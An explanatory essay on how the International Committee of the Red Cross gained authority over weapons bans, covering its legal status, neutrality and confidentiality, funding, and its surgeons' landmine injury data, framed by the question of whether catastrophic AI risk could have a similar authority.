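# The International Committee of the Red Cross as an authority in weapons bans, and whether catastrophic AI risk could have an equivalent

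## What the ICRC is and how weapons come to be banned

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva, Switzerland. It protects and assists victims of armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. It also proposes changes to IHL, including rules on weapons such as anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. It has no vote at treaty conferences and cannot compel anyone to act, but governments have cited its findings when they banned or restricted weapons.

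Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, through misuse or by acting outside their makers' control. Whether another body could gain standing on this risk similar to the ICRC's on weapons depends a good deal on where the ICRC's standing comes from. Its basis is partly legal.

### A private association with public duties

The Swiss businessman Henry Dunant and four other men founded the ICRC in Geneva in February 1863. Dunant had come upon the wounded of the Battle of Solferino, in northern Italy, in June 1859. He organised local people to help them and later wrote a book proposing permanent relief societies. In 1864, at the committee's initiative, governments adopted the first Geneva Convention, on the care of wounded soldiers.

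The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law. The *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) place it under Article 60 and following of the Swiss Civil Code, which also govern ordinary clubs and societies. Governments have no seats in its supreme body, the Assembly, which consists of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens who choose its new members. All of them except the president and vice-president are volunteers.

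Unlike an ordinary club, the ICRC has wartime functions under the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, and their Additional Protocols of 1977. It may visit prisoners of war and interned civilians, it runs an agency that traces missing people, and it may offer its services to any party to a conflict. *Tools to do the job* (Debuf, 2016) lists forty articles of the Conventions, seven of Protocol I and one of Protocol II that name the ICRC.

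Debuf describes the result as a hybrid, because governments neither founded nor run the ICRC but did define its functions and have come to treat it much like an international organisation. She was a legal adviser at the ICRC when she wrote this, so she had an interest in the conclusion, but what states have done supports it. By 2015, 95 states had signed agreements that gave the ICRC a legal status like that of intergovernmental bodies, and eight more had done something similar through their own legislation. Some governments were reluctant, including the US, whose State Department refused for several years to treat the ICRC as an international organisation, until Congress amended the law and a presidential order put the change into effect in 1988.

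Until 1990 the ICRC had the consultative status at the United Nations that is open to non-governmental organisations in general, and which more than 4,000 of them now hold. On 16 October 1990 the General Assembly invited it to take part in the Assembly's work as an observer. An observer can attend meetings, receive documents and speak on matters within its competence, but cannot vote. According to the ICRC (1990), 138 member states sponsored the resolution, which passed without a vote, and no institution outside government had received the status before. Italy's representative, who presented the text, told the Assembly that the sponsors did not regard it as a precedent, because the Geneva Conventions made the ICRC unique. India, Pakistan and the United States agreed. The Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Olympic Committee, among others, have since obtained the same status.

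The ICRC's treaty duties mostly concern people in the hands of an enemy, and its mandate on weapons is more limited. Article 36 of Protocol I requires each state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful (a "weapons review"), but it gives the ICRC no part in this. The ICRC's work on weapons law rests mainly on the Statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (1986), which give it the task of spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing "any development thereof". Debuf allows that the Statutes may not count as a treaty. They carry weight because a conference open to all parties to the Geneva Conventions adopted them by consensus. Governments have therefore accepted that the ICRC may propose new law on weapons, but they have not promised to follow its proposals.

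### The rest of the Red Cross, and the campaign groups

Most people who have dealt with "the Red Cross" have dealt with a national society, such as the American Red Cross. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (the Movement) consists of the ICRC, about 190 national societies, and their federation, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC).

The national societies are much closer to governments than the ICRC is. Each country can have only one, and its government must recognise it as an auxiliary to the public authorities in humanitarian work. Each society is subject to national law, although the Movement's Statutes require it to keep enough autonomy to follow the Movement's principles. The IFRC links the societies and coordinates their relief after disasters. It has had its own observer status since 1994. The UN General Assembly's *Observer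 status for the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent* (1994) bases that status on the societies' role as auxiliaries, whereas the 1990 resolution bases the ICRC's on its duties under the Conventions.

Henry Davison, who chaired the American Red Cross's War Council in the First World War, wanted the federation to replace the ICRC in international affairs. He called the committee's members "amiable but somewhat ineffective Geneva gentlemen" and wanted a body with representatives from all countries. The federation was founded in 1919, but the ICRC kept its role and its Swiss membership. Debuf reports that observers now generally see the single nationality as a safeguard, because the members act in a private capacity and come from one neutral country, so no warring state has a representative on the committee whom its enemy might distrust.

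Campaign groups differ from all of these bodies because they set their own mission. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was founded in 1992 to get rid of landmines and could say so from the start. When the ICRC took up the issue, it already had obligations to people on every side of a war. It needs the consent of the warring parties to reach those people, and it usually raises its complaints in confidence.

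### Two rules for every weapon

IHL contains two general rules that apply to every weapon, whether or not a treaty names it, in wars between states and within them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes both rules from the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, which binds states through their settled practice, without their having to sign a treaty.

One rule protects soldiers by prohibiting weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which means harm to combatants beyond what a military purpose requires. The classic example is the exploding bullet. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, governments renounced explosive or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The Declaration's reasoning was that an army needs only to disable enemy soldiers. A bullet that enters a man's body has usually disabled him already, so if it then bursts inside him, it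 worsens his wound or makes his death certain without helping the army. According to the ICRC, the Declaration was the first time states formally gave up an inhumane weapon.

The other rule protects civilians by prohibiting indiscriminate weapons, meaning weapons that cannot be aimed at military targets or whose effects cannot be limited to them. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, a commentary on customary law, gives the example of a biological weapon. An army might release a disease over a barracks, but it could not then control where the infection spread. The rule concerns the nature of the weapon, and a lawful weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack, as when a soldier fires a rifle blindly into a town. The commentary acknowledges a weakness in the definition, which covers weapons whose effects exceed the limits set by IHL but does not state those limits. The ICRC's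 lawyers had to infer them from the practice of states.

The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's principal court, relied on both rules in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Few governments dispute the rules, but they disagree about how the rules apply to a given weapon, because "unnecessary" depends on how much military use the weapon has, and each state reviews its own arsenal. A treaty on a single weapon settles that dispute for the states that join it, and can add duties that the general rules lack. For example, the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require states to destroy their stockpiles and clear contaminated land (ICRC, 2017).

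Some treaties restrict a weapon without banning it. Incendiary weapons such as napalm remain lawful in many circumstances, but states may not drop them from aircraft on a military target among a concentration of civilians. A treaty also binds only its parties, and parties can leave. In its *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) for the UN committee on disarmament, the ICRC deplored Lithuania's decision to withdraw from the cluster munitions convention and noted that only three states had joined it since 2020.

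### Humanitarian disarmament

During the Cold War, weapons negotiations were mostly about keeping a balance between rival states. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers so that neither would fear falling behind. Such agreements, known as arms control, aim at stability between states and must be made by the states that have the weapons.

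Humanitarian disarmament means banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people. This motive already lay behind the 1868 Declaration and the ban on poison gas, but the mine ban of 1997 and the treaties after it changed who could take part and what evidence counted. Generals and diplomats have the relevant knowledge when the question is how many missiles each side needs, but surgeons, mine-clearers and survivors can also contribute when it is what injuries mines cause. States that have never owned the weapon also have a reason to negotiate, because their citizens may be among the victims. This makes it possible to negotiate treaties without the major military powers, though those powers may then stay outside them.

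The table gives the year in which states adopted each instrument. Several took effect later.

| Weapon | Year | Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1925 | Geneva Protocol | Bans use in war, along with the use of biological weapons; later conventions (1972 and 1993) also ban possession |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Protocol IV to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently |
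| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | Ottawa treaty | Bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since January 2021 | Bans use and possession for its parties, which include no nuclear-armed state |
| Autonomous weapon systems | Open | None | States discuss limits in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the CCW |

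An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a text.

### Legitimating authority

A body has legitimating authority when governments can accept its judgement as non-partisan grounds for changing their policy. For example, a defence minister who wants to give up a weapon will have to justify the decision to generals, allies and the opposition. If the minister cites campaigners' demands or a rival state's proposal, critics can reply that these people had their own reasons. A finding from a body with no stake in who wins the next war is harder to dismiss. The effect of such a finding is difficult to measure, partly because the minister may already have decided and only want a way to justify the decision.

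The ICRC's authority comes from its legal mandate, its first-hand expertise, and its reputation for taking no side. The mandate entitles it to a hearing, and governments have cited that mandate themselves. In the 1990 debate at the United Nations, the speakers justified the ICRC's observer status by the Geneva Conventions. Its expertise comes from working inside wars. In 1989 it had an average of 590 delegates abroad and was active in nearly 90 countries, and it counted 130 armed conflicts in 2024. Its reputation for taking no side can be lost, and no treaty can confer it.

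Other bodies often have one of these without the rest. A military laboratory may understand a weapon's effects better than any ICRC surgeon, but it answers to a government that may want the weapon. A UN agency may have a firm mandate but member states that want different things from it.

The sources can also conflict. The Movement's principle of neutrality forbids it to take sides in hostilities or join political controversies, so that it keeps "the confidence of all". Calling for a ban on a weapon comes close to joining such a controversy whenever some governments own the weapon and mean to keep it. The ICRC has responded by arguing from medicine and law and leaving aside which state gains or loses.

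### From the hospital to the treaty

That way of arguing shapes the ICRC's work on a weapon, which runs roughly as follows. The ICRC first has to keep the trust of every warring party, since otherwise its staff would not reach the wounded. Its surgeons then record what the weapon does to the body and who the victims are, and its lawyers compare those findings with the two weapons rules. Armies usually reply that they need the weapon. The ICRC has to test that claim, and the opinion of experienced soldiers counts for more than its own here. If the case holds up, the ICRC takes a public position and gives governments expert advice and draft wording while they negotiate.

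This order is not always possible. When armies have hardly used a weapon, surgeons have few wounds to record, so the ICRC must argue from what the weapon is designed to do. For nuclear weapons, it has instead relied on the fact that no state or organisation could adequately help the survivors of a detonation in or near a populated area.

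## Neutrality and what it costs

An army that controls a battlefield also controls who enters its hospitals and prisons, and it seldom admits outsiders it expects to help its enemy. The ICRC relies on its neutrality to overcome that suspicion. A separate principle, impartiality, requires it to help people according to need, whichever side they belong to.

Maslen and Herby (1998) call neutrality "a means to an end, not an end in itself" in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. Both worked in the ICRC's Legal Division and took part in the negotiations on the Ottawa treaty. For them, the end was to protect and help victims on every side. On this reading, neutrality forbids the ICRC to favour a warring party but allows it to oppose a weapon.

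### Access through confidentiality

In wars between states, the ICRC has the right to visit prisoners and interview them without witnesses. In civil wars, which make up most current conflicts, it can only offer its services, and a government or armed group may refuse.

What the delegates learn normally stays between them and the authorities. If prisoners report beatings, for example, the delegates ask the prison's governor or his superiors for changes. The ICRC reserves the right to speak out publicly when violations are serious and repeated, its delegates have seen them or have reliable evidence, confidential appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims.

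The ICRC's *Annual Report 2025 Overview* counts 1,437 visits to 557 places of detention, which held 678,337 people. Delegates followed 22,036 of these people individually, including 5,572 prisoners of war. The ICRC also supported 669 hospitals. At the 129 where its staff worked on site or directly monitored the work, doctors recorded 111,739 surgical admissions for weapon wounds.

The ICRC's work on weapons draws on what its staff see when governments let them in. In March 1984, during the Iran–Iraq War, an ICRC team visited 160 wounded soldiers in Tehran hospitals. The ICRC then announced, without naming Iraq, that their symptoms pointed to the recent use of substances prohibited by international law. Later that month, UN investigators confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun against Iranian troops, also without naming Iraq.

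Contact with armies works in a similar way. The ICRC employs professional military officers who discuss IHL with armed forces. In 2025 its staff spoke about it with 139,843 members of armies, police forces, security services and armed groups. These relationships matter when the ICRC opposes a weapon, because officers hear the criticism from people who know their work and have not attacked them in public.

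By its own count, the ICRC was in contact with only 64% of the armed groups that concerned it in 2025, up from about 60% a year earlier. Most of the discussions were about access and the safety of its staff. It raised specific complaints with only 28% of groups about the treatment of people.

Maslen and Herby compare the ICRC with the ICBL, the campaign coalition. The ICBL could publicly criticise particular governments. The ICRC did not do so, but its status and its officers gave it access to government and military circles that campaign groups often lacked. The two approaches were probably more useful together than alone, since a defence ministry under public attack had somebody it could talk to.

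### Condemning the weapon and not its users

The early model for this approach dates from the First World War. German troops released chlorine near Ypres, in Belgium, in April 1915, and Britain and France soon used gas as well. In February 1918 the ICRC published an appeal urging all the belligerents to give up gas warfare. The ICRC called it criminal and warned that each side would try to outdo the other, but did not say which side had started it.

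Each side responded to the appeal by blaming the other, and both used gas until the Armistice. Governments banned the use of gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but by then many soldiers and politicians also wanted a ban, so it is hard to say how much the appeal contributed.

The ICRC waited longer over landmines. Its surgeons treated mine casualties throughout the 1980s, and a protocol to the CCW had restricted the use of mines since 1980. The ICRC did not call for a complete ban, a step towards the Ottawa treaty, until February 1994, more than a year after the ICBL was founded. Mines were standard equipment in most armies, so the call put it at odds with many of the commanders whose permission it needed. Some critics think such caution holds issues back.

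Once the ICRC had taken its position, it could present the ban as a judgement on mines in general, without accusing Cambodia's factions, the Soviet army in Afghanistan, or any other user. Governments also preferred a ban that accused no one. The first Austrian draft of the Ottawa treaty prohibited mines because they were "excessively injurious" and had indiscriminate effects. Some states objected that this implied they had been breaking the law. The next draft dropped the reasoning and just had each state promise never to use mines.

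This method is neutral about who uses the weapon, but a ban affects some armies more than others. At the treaty conference in Oslo in 1997, the United States sought an exception for the Korean peninsula, where its defence plans relied on mines, and the other delegations rejected it. A government in that position could fairly say that the ICRC had supported a rule that hurt it more than its rivals. The ICRC answers that it judges a weapon by the harm it does to people, whoever owns it. This defends the ICRC's motives but does not remove the unequal effect.

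The ICRC still follows this practice. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to open negotiations on autonomous weapons without committing themselves to a binding treaty. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel had been the main opponents of a binding text. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, but the remarks the newspaper quoted from the ICRC's statement did not name any state.

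### What silence has cost

The ICRC keeps its criticism confidential in exchange for access. This arrangement fails when the ICRC stays confidential but gets little or no access.

The worst case is the Second World War. By the autumn of 1942 the ICRC's leaders had reports that Germany was deporting and killing Jews. On 14 October they met to discuss a draft public appeal, worded in general terms and naming no government. Many members had favoured publishing it. Philipp Etter, a committee member and Switzerland's president that year, spoke against it, and the committee dropped it. Its members feared that an appeal would achieve nothing and endanger their work for prisoners of war.

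The 1929 Geneva Convention protected prisoners of war, and ICRC delegates visited British, American and French prisoners in German camps. No equivalent treaty protected civilians, and Germany refused the ICRC access to Soviet prisoners, about three million of whom died. The ICRC's silence therefore helped to protect some prisoners but did nothing for the people in greatest danger. It had almost no access to the extermination camps, so it had little access there to lose by protesting.

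Access could also mislead the ICRC. In June 1944 an ICRC delegate visited the Theresienstadt ghetto, which the SS had cleaned up and staged for the visit, and wrote a favourable report. In 2015 the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, said the organisation had failed during the Holocaust because it had lost its moral compass.

A later case shows a milder version of the problem. In 2003 ICRC delegates found American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, and reported this confidentially to US commanders. The public learned of the abuse from photographs in April 2004. When a newspaper published the ICRC's report in May, the ICRC objected to the leak. The delegates had followed their method, and their warnings had led to some improvements, but the photographs caused the scandal and brought prosecutions.

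Silence about who uses a weapon is easier to defend than silence about who is killing or torturing people. Knowing who is responsible is necessary to stop a massacre but matters less for banning mines, which mainly requires knowing what mines do.

### Withholding evidence from courts

ICRC delegates are sometimes the only outsiders who have seen inside a camp, so prosecutors want their testimony. In February 1993, while the UN was setting up a tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, the ICRC declared that nobody could compel its staff to testify about armed conflicts. It argued that testifying would break its promise of confidentiality, undermine the trust of authorities and victims, and perhaps lead authorities to deny it access to other victims.

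The tribunal ruled on this in the case of Blagoje Simić and four other men. The prosecution wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter, who was willing to testify. On 27 July 1999 the judges refused to hear him because they found that customary international law gave the ICRC an absolute right not to disclose its information. One of the three judges, David Hunt, wrote separately that he would have weighed the ICRC's interest in confidentiality against the need for the evidence in each case.

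Governments then wrote a similar protection into the rules of the International Criminal Court, the permanent court for war crimes. Under Rule 73, the court cannot obtain information that the ICRC gained through its work unless the ICRC agrees or has already published it. If the evidence is very important, the two must consult, but the ICRC can still refuse. The court can use the same evidence if it comes independently from someone else.

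*Non-Disclosure Of Evidence Before International Criminal Tribunals* (Jeannet, 2001) reports that the 1999 ruling would have helped to persuade doubtful diplomats in those negotiations. The tribunal did not publish it until October, several weeks after the session on the rule. The ICRC already knew the result but kept it confidential.

Jeannet was the ICRC's legal adviser on this subject, so his account comes from one side of the argument. He acknowledges that the privilege can do harm, and opens by asking whether it is worse to see a guilty person go free or to lose access to someone who may die without help. The ICRC has chosen to protect its access. It is hard to test whether one delegate's testimony would lead prisons elsewhere to turn the ICRC away, because the ICRC has avoided such testimony.

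The privilege does less harm to the ICRC's work on weapons, because its surgeons can publish figures on wounds without saying whose weapon caused them or identifying a patient. Readers still have to take more on trust, since they cannot inspect the confidential files behind a public statement.

### Who pays

No state has to fund the ICRC, but governments have supplied about 82% of its budget on average over five years, according to the ICRC's *Our finances*. In 2025 it received CHF 1.76 billion, of which 72 governments and the European Commission gave over CHF 1.47 billion, or 84%. That share fell from 90% in the ICRC's 2024 figures because government payments shrank while private gifts grew from a low level, so the fall does not mean that the ICRC has found a broad new base of support.

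The ICRC's *Appeal 2026 Overview* (2026) plans for a much smaller organisation:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | CHF 2.20 billion (final) | CHF 1.8 billion (initial) |
| Headquarters budget | CHF 243 million | CHF 200 million |
| Staff | 17,691 | 15,124 |

The ICRC had 17,337 staff in 2025, according to its shorter web summary. When it announced its 2026 budget, it said it would cut about 2,900 full-time positions, a third of them through voluntary departures and unfilled vacancies. It had already announced about 1,800 job losses in 2023. In Devex's *The Red Cross is losing thousands of jobs*, the ICRC's chief spokesperson, Christian Cardon, attributed the latest cuts to reduced funding from the United States, Britain and Germany, among others.

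The United States is the ICRC's most important donor. In 2025 the director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said it provided a quarter of the budget, according to Swissinfo's *No immediate US threat to ICRC funding*. He also said the ICRC had answered a US government questionnaire on the relevance of its work. In July 2026 the United States announced about $133 million for that year's appeal, roughly 6% of the total, though this may not be its only payment for the year. The State Department justified the grant by saying that the ICRC's neutral mandate gives it access to combat zones where other groups face more limits, according to Martí Noticias' *EEUU anuncia más de 200 millones de dólares en ayuda humanitaria*.

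The ICRC's list of main donors looks partisan to some governments. Its Donor Support Group had 26 members in July 2025, 23 of them governments (ICRC, 2025). Nineteen of these governments were Western, and the others were Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Russia, China and Israel were not members. A government at war with a Western ally can cite this list to accuse the ICRC of bias without showing that any donor influenced a decision.

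The ICRC's record on weapons is some evidence against donor influence. It supported the Ottawa treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the TPNW while its largest donor, the United States, stayed out of all three. Money more plausibly affects where the ICRC works. Donors placed few or no restrictions on 45% of its 2025 funding, compared with about 30% in a usual year. They tied the rest to particular countries or purposes, so the ICRC can more easily fund its work in wars that interest donors.

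### Accusations from warring parties

In March 2022 Ukrainian officials objected to the ICRC's plan to open an office in Rostov-on-Don, in southern Russia, because they feared it would legitimise Russia's removal of Ukrainian civilians. That July an explosion killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners of war at Olenivka, in Russian-held territory. The ICRC asked to visit but did not get in. President Volodymyr Zelensky criticised the ICRC for not doing enough to reach prisoners, and it replied that it could not force its way into a prison.

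The Belarus Red Cross made matters worse in 2023, when its head said that it had helped to bring children from occupied parts of Ukraine to Belarus. The IFRC suspended it that December. The ICRC does not control national societies like this one, but they share its name and emblem, and few people in a war zone know the difference.

After Hamas took hostages from Israel in October 2023, Israeli ministers condemned the ICRC for failing to visit them. Eli Cohen, then foreign minister, said it had no right to exist if it could not visit the hostages. Hamas never allowed the visits. Israel meanwhile stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees, and many Palestinians accused the ICRC of doing too little for them. In October 2025 Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, formally barred the ICRC from visiting detainees whom Israel holds as "unlawful combatants", citing security.

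Complaints from both sides do not establish whether the ICRC is neutral. Its defenders sometimes cite them as proof of neutrality, but the ICRC could be failing both sides. A government also has reasons to blame the ICRC for something its enemy did, so its complaints do not prove bias.

Lost access is a better sign that a party no longer trusts the ICRC's neutrality, especially when a state refuses visits that the Geneva Conventions require. But a state may keep everyone out because it has something to hide, whatever it thinks of the ICRC. The loss of trust is clearer when one side admits other outsiders but excludes the ICRC, or when officers who used to meet its staff stop doing so.

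Attacks on staff are harder to interpret. The Movement counted 35 staff and volunteers killed by violence while on duty in 2025, according to Libnanews' *La Croix-Rouge appelle à protéger les secours avant la conférence de Jordanie*. Some attackers may have seen them as enemies, and others may not have cared who they were.

But Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched an initiative with the ICRC in 2024 to strengthen respect for IHL, and about 100 states had joined by the end of 2025. China hosted an event for it in Beijing that December, although it gives too little to be one of the ICRC's main donors.

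The clearest sign that the ICRC had lost authority on weapons would be a government rejecting a medical finding because it came from the ICRC. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa treaty, but they cited the military threat from Russia and did not dispute the ICRC's account of what mines do to people.

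## Turning war wounds into evidence against landmines

The ICRC's case against landmines began with hospital records. Hospital staff filled in a standard form for each wounded patient. The ICRC pooled the forms from several hospitals, its doctors published the results in medical journals, and it then called in outside experts to discuss what governments could do. According to *Mines*, a 1994 ICRC statement, its surgeons had reported for some time that mines caused some of the worst injuries they saw, and its Medical Division then decided to study the problem as a whole.

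There are two main types of anti-personnel mine. A blast mine usually lies just under the soil and explodes when someone steps on it. A fragmentation mine stands above the ground and throws out pieces of metal when someone hits a trip wire. Armies first used anti-personnel mines to stop the enemy from removing anti-tank mines. By the early 1990s, soldiers and irregular fighters were also laying them haphazardly in large numbers, mostly in poor countries.

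### From the ward to the database

For a long time, few people outside the affected countries knew much about landmine injuries. In *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (1994), ICRC surgeon Robin Coupland and chief medical officer Rémi Russbach noted that military doctors sometimes left mine wounds out of their articles or discussed them only as combat casualties. Coupland and Russbach thought the humanitarian problem might have come to light earlier if military doctors had looked beyond their own soldiers.

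ICRC hospitals registered patients on arrival and tried to record how, where and when they had been injured. Some patients would not say, because the position of a minefield can be a military secret. In July 1990 the ICRC began to pool its records in a single database. By early 1994 it held records of 17,414 patients from five hospitals, which treated people wounded in the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan.

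By 1997 the database covered more than 26,000 patients, 27% of them mine victims, according to Coupland's *Assistance for Victims of Anti-personnel Mines*, an ICRC booklet. Because the hospitals kept the same kind of record for every patient, Coupland could compare mines with other weapons:

| Cause of wound | Average days in hospital | Average number of operations | Units of blood per 100 patients |
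|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 18.1 | 1.9 | 50 |
| Fragments | 13.7 | 2.1 | 50 |
| Buried mine | 32.3 | 4.0 | 320 |

A patient who had stepped on a buried mine needed about twice as many operations as one with a bullet wound, and more than six times as much blood. The comparison probably makes bullets look less harmful than they are, because those that hit the head or chest often kill people before they reach a surgeon, and those deaths do not appear in the table. But it is a reliable measure of how much work mine injuries make for a hospital, and a surgeon who spends a day on one mine victim has less time for other patients.

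### Three patterns of injury

*Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (Coupland and Korver, 1991), published in the *British Medical Journal*, was the most influential medical account of mine wounds. The two surgeons reviewed the records of 757 mine patients at two ICRC hospitals and sorted the injuries by what had set off the mine.

In pattern 1, the patient had stood on a buried mine. The explosion usually tore off the foot or part of the leg, and often wounded the other leg, the genitals and the arms. An injury that seemed confined to the foot could include ruined muscle further up the leg, hidden by skin that had fallen back into place. These patients needed the most blood and operating time, and surgeons always had to amputate one or both legs.

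In pattern 2, the mine had gone off near the patient, who had perhaps touched a trip wire. Fragments hit the body more or less at random. They usually wounded the legs, but surgeons were less likely to amputate, and wounds to the head, neck, chest or abdomen were common.

In pattern 3, the patient had been handling the mine. This happened to mine-clearers, soldiers laying mines and children who picked them up. The explosion severely injured the hands, arms and face. Eye injuries were common in all three patterns.

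Coupland's booklet breaks down 720 of these cases. About 50% followed pattern 2, 30% pattern 1 and 5% pattern 3, while 15% did not fit the scheme. Fragment wounds were therefore more common than the lost leg people tend to associate with mines. The surgeons still had reason to stress buried mines, because these are hard to find and the most likely to remain long after a war.

Doctors still use the classification, but it has drawbacks. *Pattern of blast injuries. A systematic review* found that many later studies gave only the pattern without describing the injuries in detail, and that some left injuries outside the patterns unexplained. The scheme is still reliable evidence of how a mine works. The finding that a buried blast mine destroys the leg that steps on it would hold even if most victims never reached a hospital. Estimates of how many people mines hurt, and who those people are, depend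 much more on which victims the surgeons saw.

### Reading the 1994 figures

Coupland and Russbach had detailed information on 3,264 of the mine patients in the database. Surgeons had amputated all or part of one leg from 1,284 (39.3%) and of both legs from 110 (3.4%). Most of the others had not stepped on a buried mine.

The article puts hospital mortality at 3.8%, or 143 patients, but 143 is 4.4% of 3,264, and 3.8% would be 124 patients. This may be a mistake, or the percentage may be based on a larger group of about 3,760 patients, which would include some without detailed records, though the article does not mention one. The discrepancy is too small to affect the case against mines.

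The paper also counted 1,057 patients, or 32.4%, as non-combatants, based on age and sex. Women, girls, and males under 16 or over 50 counted as non-combatants, and all other males as possible combatants. This avoids asking wounded people which side they fought for, a question many would have had good reason not to answer.

The ICRC's method can misclassify people in both directions. It counts a 14-year-old boy carrying a rifle as a non-combatant and a 30-year-old farmer as a possible soldier. The second error is probably much more common. *Landmine injuries at the Emergency Management Center in Erbil, Iraq* covers 285 mine patients, almost 97% of them civilians. But 95% were male, and 47% were men aged 19 to 35. The method would have put nearly all of those men in the wrong group. In Cambodia, a researcher at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine found in 1992 that only 27%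 of the males injured by mines were involved in military activity.

The 32.4% is therefore best read as a minimum, though it is hard to say how much higher the true share was. Chris Giannou, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign against mines, cautioned against assuming that most victims are always civilians. Giannou (1997) wrote in *Antipersonnel landmines* that the majority are military in most wars, and that nearly all are civilians or mine-clearers only after the fighting ends.

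After the communist government in Kabul fell in April 1992, refugees began to go home from Pakistan. The number of mine patients in the hospitals on the Afghan border doubled from about 50 to 100 a month. The share who were women rose from 2% to 6%, and the share who were children rose from 14% to 25%.

### The victims whom surgeons never saw

Coupland and Russbach wrote that probably fewer than 10% of Afghan mine victims reached an ICRC hospital. They did not explain the estimate, and they had little information about the other victims. In *Antipersonnel mines* (1997), Coupland wrote that ICRC hospitals had treated about 15,000 mine patients in ten years, a very small part of the total from those wars.

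Many mine victims died before they reached a hospital. Some fragmentation mines jump to waist height before they explode, and Coupland reported that these kill everyone who triggers them. Other victims died on the way. Only a quarter of the ICRC's mine patients arrived within six hours, and 15% travelled for more than three days. Rebel supporters often avoided hospitals in government territory because they feared for their lives.

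Hospital records make mines look less deadly than they are. The ICRC kept a separate register of mine incidents in more than 40 countries, which by November 1996 listed 9,384 casualties, including 1,568 deaths. The death rate was about 17%, roughly four times the rate in the hospitals. Coupland thought the register also covered only a small minority of victims, so 17% is not a reliable worldwide figure either.

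A hospital also cannot work out how common mine injuries are in the surrounding country, because it does not know how many people its patients come from. Researchers have to survey households to find out. *Social cost of land mines in four countries* (Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes, 1995) reports a house-to-house survey of 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique. Coupland's booklet cites its finding that one Afghan man in ten had been in a mine incident. The booklet also cites a survey of Metuchira, a district in Mozambique, where mines had killed or injured one inhabitant in 60. The researchers concluded that the effect of mines was substantially greater than people had thought.

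Few such surveys existed. They were difficult and sometimes dangerous, and donors did not like to pay for them because surveys did not count as aid. At a conference in Tokyo in March 1997, the ICRC proposed that all agencies report mine incidents on the same form and that it collect the reports in Geneva. Mine-clearers could then use a hospital's reports to find out where its patients had been hurt.

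### What other investigators found

Other groups also reported the problem. In 1991, Physicians for Human Rights, a group of doctors who investigate abuses, and Asia Watch, a part of Human Rights Watch, published *The Coward's War*, a report on mines in Cambodia. *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995), which cites that report and an article from the same year, reports that up to 6,000 Cambodians lost a leg or foot to mines in 1990. The country had over 30,000 amputees in a population of 8.5 million, and about 5,000 more lived in camps along the Thai border.

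This fits what ICRC surgeons saw at their hospital on the same border, where mines had injured 62% of the wounded patients between 1990 and 1993. Physicians for Human Rights later studied northern Somalia, and in 1993 it and Human Rights Watch published a longer survey of the problem. *Injuries from land mines*, an editorial by McGrath and Stover (1991), appeared in the same issue of the *British Medical Journal* as Coupland and Korver's article. Rae McGrath had recently reported on a survey of Afghanistan's minefields.

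Several of these groups belonged to the ICBL, so they were not neutral about mines, and they and the ICRC read and cited each other's work. But their findings did not depend on the ICRC's patients, so their agreement with the ICRC is good evidence that its surgeons had not simply seen an unusual set of cases.

### The Montreux symposium

In April 1993 the Medical Division brought together about 60 people in Montreux, including military officers, diplomats, lawyers, doctors, mine-clearers and members of humanitarian organisations. The ICRC also invited companies that made mines, but Coupland and Russbach report that the companies did not reply. The participants received 25 expert reports beforehand and divided into six working groups.

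The participants agreed that governments urgently needed to weigh the military value of mines against the human and social harm. Neither the makers of mines nor those who laid them took responsibility for clearing them or helping the disabled. Irregular forces used mines widely and did not consider themselves bound by the rules. The harm was growing because fighters were still laying mines by the thousand, and clearing a mine cost about 100 times as much as buying and laying it. The participants also concluded that fighters used mines to terrorise civilians and ruin a country's economy, but admitted that they lacked objective data on this.

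The symposium's participants did not agree on what to do. According to ICRC (1994), which summarised the discussions for governments, most thought a complete ban would be best, partly because a ban is easier to police than a restriction. Some considered a ban unrealistic because so many mines already existed and the trade in them was so secretive. They also thought governments would accept a ban only if their armies did. The military experts present found it hard to imagine operations without mines. Participants wanted a wider range of military opinion, which the ICRC sought at a meeting of officers in January 1994.

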